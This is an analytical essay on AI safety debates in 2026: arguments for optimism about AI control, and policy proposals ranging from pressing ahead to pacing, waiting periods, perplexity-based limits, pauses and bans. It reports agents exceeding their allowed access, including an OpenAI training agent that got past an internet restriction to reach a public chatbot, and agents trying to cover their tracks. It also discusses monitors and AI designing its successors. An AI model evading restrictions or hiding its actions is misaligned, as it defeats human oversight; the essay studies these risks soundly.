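Using aligned AI to oversee other AI can work only if the most capable systems are the aligned ones and people know which those are. GPT-6.1 Astra is a discouraging example, because its persistence made it both more useful and harder to keep within bounds. If that trade-off is common, a careful company may hold back its most capable model while a careless one releases something similar. Weaker overseers also often failed against stronger opponents in the games that Engels and colleagues studied.

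Barak himself doesn't think the present course will keep aligned systems ahead, and by Mowshowitz's account, he expects people to lose control quickly if nothing changes. Mowshowitz praises the argument but notes that even the better course would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows no good way to set one or make companies obey it.

### Capability is not power

An AI might design an excellent power station, but it would still need money, land, permits and people willing to build it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this gap between planning something and doing it gives people many ways to stay in charge. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that staying in charge wouldn't require drastic policies.

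Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They distinguish *alignment*, which changes the AI to make it less likely to do harm, from *control*, which limits from outside what the AI can do. They think extra investment is likely to achieve more in control than in alignment. An access restriction can stop an agent even if nobody understands its goals, which is an advantage when alignment tests are hard to interpret.

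Kapoor and Narayanan say that already known control methods would have prevented the attack, but they don't consider the problem solved. More capable agents will need better controls, researchers' methods have to become tools that companies can use, and companies have to change so that staff use them. Alignment and control also do nothing about people who deliberately misuse AI. For that, Kapoor and Narayanan want *resilience*, meaning defences that limit the damage from specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

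They also admit that they paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in uneven bursts, as it did in hacking. The second admission hurts their argument most, because the argument relies on institutions to keep people in charge, and a leading AI company failed to use protections that already existed.

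Barak is pessimistic about resilience too. He thinks society isn't ready for the biological threats, cyber threats and economic disruption that AI could bring, and shows no sign of getting ready. Vaccine factories and secure software take years to build, even when governments agree that they want them.

Limiting access is probably easiest in a bank or a hospital, where managers can decide what an AI may use. It is harder inside an AI company, because an AI that does AI research needs code, chips and data. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it.

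Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, says in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that humanity could "trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". Shapira replies by imagining a billion such minds that think ten times as fast. Korman's answer depends on people noticing in time and being able to act from outside the data centre, for example by destroying it. People could probably still do that today, but it would be much harder once copies of the AI were running in many countries and essential services depended on them.

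### Gradual progress leaves time to correct mistakes

People learned to build safer aeroplanes partly by investigating crashes. They could make AI safer in the same way if its failures start small and grow gradually. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came home. Leaving these out would make sense if AI had a single threshold beyond which everyone died, but according to the review, experience so far shows no sign of one.

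Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support this view, which they call the *continuity hypothesis*. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The public reacted fiercely, which gives companies a reason to change.

Companies seem to have learned from earlier incidents. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training got past a restriction on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. In the summer, about a month had passed between the first violations and a similar alert, which staff then dismissed. The September alert came much faster, but two and a half hours is still a long time for a fast agent to remain active.

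These examples are biased towards agents that failed to hide what they were doing. An agent that hid its actions well wouldn't be on anyone's list, so the list can't show that all dangerous agents are clumsy. It does show that many are, which is useful while that remains true.

A commenter on the review replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem the doomers raised, that nobody could learn from a fatal failure. At some point people will still have to rely on lessons from safe failures in a situation where failure is fatal.

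The comparison also helps the optimists a little, because a person who wades in slowly can practise in the shallows and turn back. Korman expects security failures to give people many such opportunities. Shapira asks who would turn back, since he can't see anyone at the AI companies with "this big important red button". OpenAI did stop a training run in September, so at least one company had people who could intervene, but they might not have had the chance if the AI had been harder to detect.

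### If progress doubles, or AI designs its successors

Suppose a company needs four months to find a fault in a model, understand it and change its training. If it builds a new model every six months, it can apply each lesson to the next one, but if it builds one every three months, it finishes the next model before it has learned what was wrong with the last. Doubling the pace can therefore do more than halve the time for safety work, because some lessons arrive too late to be used.

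AI could speed up the safety work too. If it cut the four months to two, the company would again be ready in time. Such a speedup seems plausible for faults like the ones Chen and colleagues studied, but much less so for faults that take months of use to appear, or for changes to laws and institutions.

If AI designs its own successors, people may no longer understand the training methods, and an AI with a hidden flaw could be choosing those methods, grading the results and monitoring for problems. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each argument would hold in that case.

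| Reason for optimism | Progress goes twice as fast | AI designs its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment improves with practice | Weaker, unless safety work speeds up as well | Weak, unless people still set the goals and can trust the tests |
| AI can do safety research | Still strong for faults that people can measure | Much more necessary, but also much harder to check |
| AI can watch other AI | Holds if the monitors are trustworthy and keep up | Weak if the monitors inherit the same flaws |
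| Capability is not power | Holds in much of the economy, though defences may lag | Weakest inside the AI company, which gives the AI chips and code |
| Gradual progress leaves time | Holds in part, with less time for each lesson | Fails if progress runs away, but may hold if it doesn't |

Doubling the pace of AI progress weakens all five arguments but doesn't refute any of them. METR thinks Anthropic's models have already been improving about that fast, and people still caught most of the failures that became public this year. Christiano is less hopeful about the future. In the interview that Mowshowitz discusses, he worries that the ways companies assess risk wouldn't let them notice in time if a rapid intelligence explosion started to go wrong.

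Handing the design of successors over to AI is the greater change because people might have nothing to fall back on. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses the term *full deference* for trusting AI that people couldn't control if it turned out to be badly misaligned. Limits on the AI's access would then offer little protection, and people would have to base their trust on evidence they had gathered earlier, from systems they could still check.

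However, AI could design its successors slowly and openly. If each generation took longer than the last, as it would if returns to research were below 1, people could test every model for months before letting it build another. They could also keep choosing the tests, as Chen and colleagues did when Claude Sonnet 5 trained a version of Opus. Much of the optimists' case would then still hold, if the companies were willing to wait for the results.

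## Should development be paced, paused or pressed ahead?

Whether AI companies wait for safety results depends partly on whether anyone forces them to. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on their own technology. Campaigners for a ban think such limits are far too weak, while Donald Trump had already refused any slowdown.

| Proposal | What it would do | Some of its backers | Main cost |
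|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | Leave the pace to companies and markets | Trump, Jensen Huang, Andreessen | No extra time if AI turns out to be dangerous |
| Targeted rules | Require audits, incident reports and outside evaluators | Ball | AI could still outrun the people inspecting it |
| Pacing by law | Make companies wait between generations of models and meet safety standards | Amodei | Later benefits, and a smaller lead over rivals that don't wait |
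| Agreed limits | Have companies agree how far AI may surpass people | Altman | Later benefits, with nobody yet named to enforce the limits |
| A pause | Stop training more capable models, perhaps for ten years | Lifland and colleagues | Years of lost progress, and close monitoring of chips |
| A ban | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Soares | Whatever good superintelligence would have done |

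### The case for pressing ahead

The most sympathetic argument for speed is that sick people can't wait. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is very optimistic. Delaying it by a year would then cost 30 million lives. About eight billion people are alive today, so the delay would save more of them than it cost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than:

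30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a year of careful work would cut it to 9%, should accept the delay. But if they put the whole risk at 0.1%, no delay could lower it by enough to justify the wait. So the argument from lives saved depends mostly on how dangerous AI is and whether anyone would use the year well. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would greatly strengthen the case for caution.

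People would lose less from a slowdown if they kept the AI they already have. Rodriguez points out that even if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, researchers and businesses could still find new uses for today's models. She thinks those models alone could transform science and medicine.

Competition with China is a harder problem, because a country that slows down alone may come second. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the same proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Vice President J.D. Vance has sounded less certain than Trump, telling AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

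Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, has long opposed the doomers. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that the way to develop it safely was in the open. In January 2026 he complained that talk of doom was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. He may be right that fear discourages some useful work, but he also has a financial interest in selling AI chips. Huang testified before Congress in late 2026. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of his, passes on reports that Huang mostly said he didn't know or couldn't remember.

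Others fear what governments would do with the power to stop AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. One reason they give is that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave everyone depending on the same few systems. But pressing ahead could also concentrate power if one company automated its research first and left the others far behind.

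A RAND paper discussed in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) compares seven strategies for the United States, from all-out acceleration to a worldwide moratorium. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, recommends spending money now to keep the options open rather than choosing one, because nobody knows how close the danger is or whether countries could restrain AI together. For example, the US would need ways to check that other countries were keeping an agreement before it could safely sign one. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the US is mostly just accelerating, without investing in ways to slow down.

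### Rules that leave the speed alone

Dean Ball wants more regulation than the accelerationists but no general limit on using AI to improve AI. In Hyperdimensional, he supports making the largest companies do the following:

- Let outside evaluators work inside their development teams.
- Report worrying incidents, even those that did no real damage.
- Protect their models from theft.
- Explain their safety practices and submit to audits of whether they follow them.

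He also supports laws to prevent strong recursion, in which AI builds its successor with little or no human oversight. But he doesn't want to ban weak recursion. Companies rely on AI for safety research, and he argues that the same skills that make AI dangerous are useful for designing medicines and new materials. He compares some campaigners to environmentalists who began by opposing carbon emissions and ended up suspicious of energy use in general.

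The distinction between strong and weak recursion matters for slogans such as "Ban RSI", which The Times of Israel's *A machine without a Sabbath* attributes to the Democratic congressman Greg Casar. Ball largely agrees with the slogan if it means banning only strong recursion. If it also covers weak recursion, researchers would have to stop using AI to write code.

How well rules like Ball's work depends on what happens after an inspector finds a problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports audits but worries that they will be ineffective, since a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's AI law and another for its own use. He also thinks the companies have not fully kept their promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees,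 partly to protect trade secrets.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's law

*Pacing* means limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

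In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good response. They work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that usually wants technology to move faster. They aren't sure about the danger but favour preparing now, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

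Two months later Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that he survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago, so he is hardly indifferent to the cost of delay. But he had become convinced that safety work could no longer keep up. He proposed three steps, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises:

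1. AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access to their offices, systems and training processes, and let them publish what they find.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in capability. Governments might need to relax competition law, since rivals who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.
3. Governments seek a wider agreement, above all with China, that allows for the risk of secret cheating.

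Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Amodei thought the extra time would be worthwhile only if companies used it to fix their monitoring and containment, improve alignment and testing, and learn more about what happens inside a model.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further, with principles for a law. He would apply them to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists all five:

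1. *Risk assessment.* Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and audits.* A government agency or a licensed outside body tests the models, and officials can stop the training, use or release of one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Independent evaluators get access close to that of an employee.
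4. *A waiting period.* A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.
5. *Standards that rise with capability.* Officials can block a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

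Anthropic has started a smaller version of the waiting period on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. The company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

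### What a waiting period would do

Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every three months, and each generation has to help build the next. If the company adds a 90-day wait to each generation and can do nothing useful during it, each generation takes about six months, so it produces two a year instead of four. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
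|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 a year | 1.9 a year | 1.5 a year | 1.3 a year |
| Three months | 4 a year | 3.5 a year | 2.4 a year | 2 a year |
| One month | 12 a year | 8.2 a year | 4 a year | 3 a year |

A fixed wait between models slows a fast developer much more than a slow one. Even if AI could build its successor in an afternoon, a company that waited 90 days each time would get through only about four generations a year. This is presumably why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The wait would also give people time to study each model before it helped build another.

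The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would keep working during the wait. Older models could still help, and human researchers could prepare the next training run. If all of that work overlapped with the wait, a company might lose three months of the newest model's help but no generations.

The wait also limits how often new generations arrive, but not how large each improvement is. In Ord's example, progress is explosive even though every generation takes three months. Officials might therefore have to use their power to extend the wait after an unusually large jump. They would also have to stop companies from avoiding the wait by splitting a large advance into small ones.

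### Rivals, incumbents and promises nobody can check

If one company slows down, its competitors may overtake it. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its training run. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he considers six weeks substantial. Rodriguez explains that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

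A law could solve this problem inside the United States, where every company near the frontier would have to wait, but not abroad. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace and never waited, two full 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. But they might fall behind anyway if they couldn't get enough chips, and Amodei supports three bills intended to restrict China's access to them. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, so he is less worried about giving up some of it for safety.

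Another complaint is that the rules would protect companies like Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called that a convenient line for accelerationists and judged that Amodei and Clark were sincere. Anthropic could still benefit from the rules even if they are.

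The details of a proposed rule matter more than the motives behind it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A new law with similar limits would exempt nearly every start-up, but it could still hurt a challenger, which would take on all these duties just as it became a serious competitor. The waiting period, though, would probably hurt the leading company most, because rivals could catch up while it waited.

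Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes the better objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for clear procedures, and wants evaluators and licensed testers to do part of the work so that no single official would know everything. But a government could still use its power to block models against a company it disliked.

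Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for investors. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so the delay is probably real. But only Anthropic decides when it has done enough safety work to start, and it decides what counts as safety research during the 14-day wait.

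An embedded evaluator with access to the company's training logs could check most of this. Until someone does, the delay is weak evidence about what a company gives up by pacing development voluntarily. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggest limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still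 monitor what their models were doing.

Altman wrote in a post that this was "not a natural position" for him, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He has spent years promoting faster progress.

Altman and Brockman want to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

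"Typical" here means the geometric mean. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

OpenAI has started to publish figures, and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and leave out the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't verify the figures, because they come from OpenAI's private code.

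Perplexity is an especially odd way to compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next word, yet nobody would have called those models superintelligent. Perplexity might still show that one model is well ahead of another, but judging how far ahead of people it is would require a different measure.

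The two companies also disagree about who should be in charge. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman want shared standards and give governments no specific role. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

### Pausing and banning

The October 2025 statement that Hinton and Bengio signed calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on safety and strong public support for building it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that slowing the development of superintelligence would do nothing about the danger it would pose once built. His organisation, ControlAI, has given the US Congress a draft bill that would ban superintelligence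 and leave other AI development alone. In the UK, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in September 2026.

Miotti would be right if nobody could learn to make superintelligence safe, because slowing down would then only postpone the disaster. But if safety work can succeed and needs several more years, slowing down could prevent the disaster. The ban would also be hard to apply, because a developer might not know that a model was superintelligent until after training it. The law would therefore have to forbid some less capable models too, even though they would be useful and probably safe.

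Yudkowsky and Soares accept that drawback. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest a treaty under which nobody could keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They chose such a low number because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. They also think governments must be willing to destroy a secret data centre, even in a country that hasn't signed. Attacking one would be a serious risk for a danger that many experts doubt, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, refusing to take that risk would be worse.

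In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed enforcing a pause through chip design. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley. They want manufacturers to spend about ten years making inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Inference-only chips would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. People could keep using AI, and officials would only have to watch the few companies that can make advanced chips.

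The idea is clever, but somebody would still have to deal with the training chips companies already own. AI could also keep improving without new training, since agents running on the permitted chips could find better prompts and tools for existing models. The proposal allows manufacturers to limit this by making chips that run only approved models, but then someone would have to decide which models to approve.

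The AI Futures Project also wants a pause or a substantial slowdown. But in the *AI 2027* ending where a slowdown lets people survive, a few dozen people hold the power, which gives some support to the accelerationists' worry about who would control a slower process.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether he would support a pause that included every country, since that would remove his first reason. Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe AI can't be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how he would know in time.

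### Should people ever hand over control?

A pause would give people time to align AI, but they would still have to decide how much authority to give it. *Handoverism* is the view that humanity should eventually let AI run things. Hardly any AI company leaders defend it in public, but in November 2026 the companies were arguing about who secretly believed it.

Dean Ball described the pressure to hand control to AI in a Harvard lecture, which became OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects the pressure to come from competition. If human managers only slowed a company down, its owners would have a strong reason to let AI run it instead. He thinks many people in AI quietly expect something like this. Ball works for OpenAI, but his impression of what others believe is not evidence of any company's plans.

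On 25 November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some people at Anthropic wanted to cede authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Dario Amodei replied the same day that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He compared it to autocracy, writing that people should not give up self-determination even if an autocrat made better and faster decisions than a democracy.

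Amodei's rivals have also said that humans should stay in control. Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. Amodei complained that some of his competitors repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as Anthropic's.

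He separates governing the world from doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating jobs is often good, though he wants limits on AI that builds AI. The distinction is sensible but gets harder to maintain as the jobs get bigger. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations have done well by giving more and more of themselves over to machines. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz writes that he believes Amodei is sincere but thinks no company has a plan that would withstand the pressure to hand over more. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

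Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by asking people whether they wanted AI like this at all. Amodei told CBS in September that some form of joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction, and that it would take years to arrange. By then those governments may find it hard to refuse the technology. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can return to the old system next week, but a government whose army, courts and tax office all depended on AI might keep the legal right to switch it off without being able to do so in practice.
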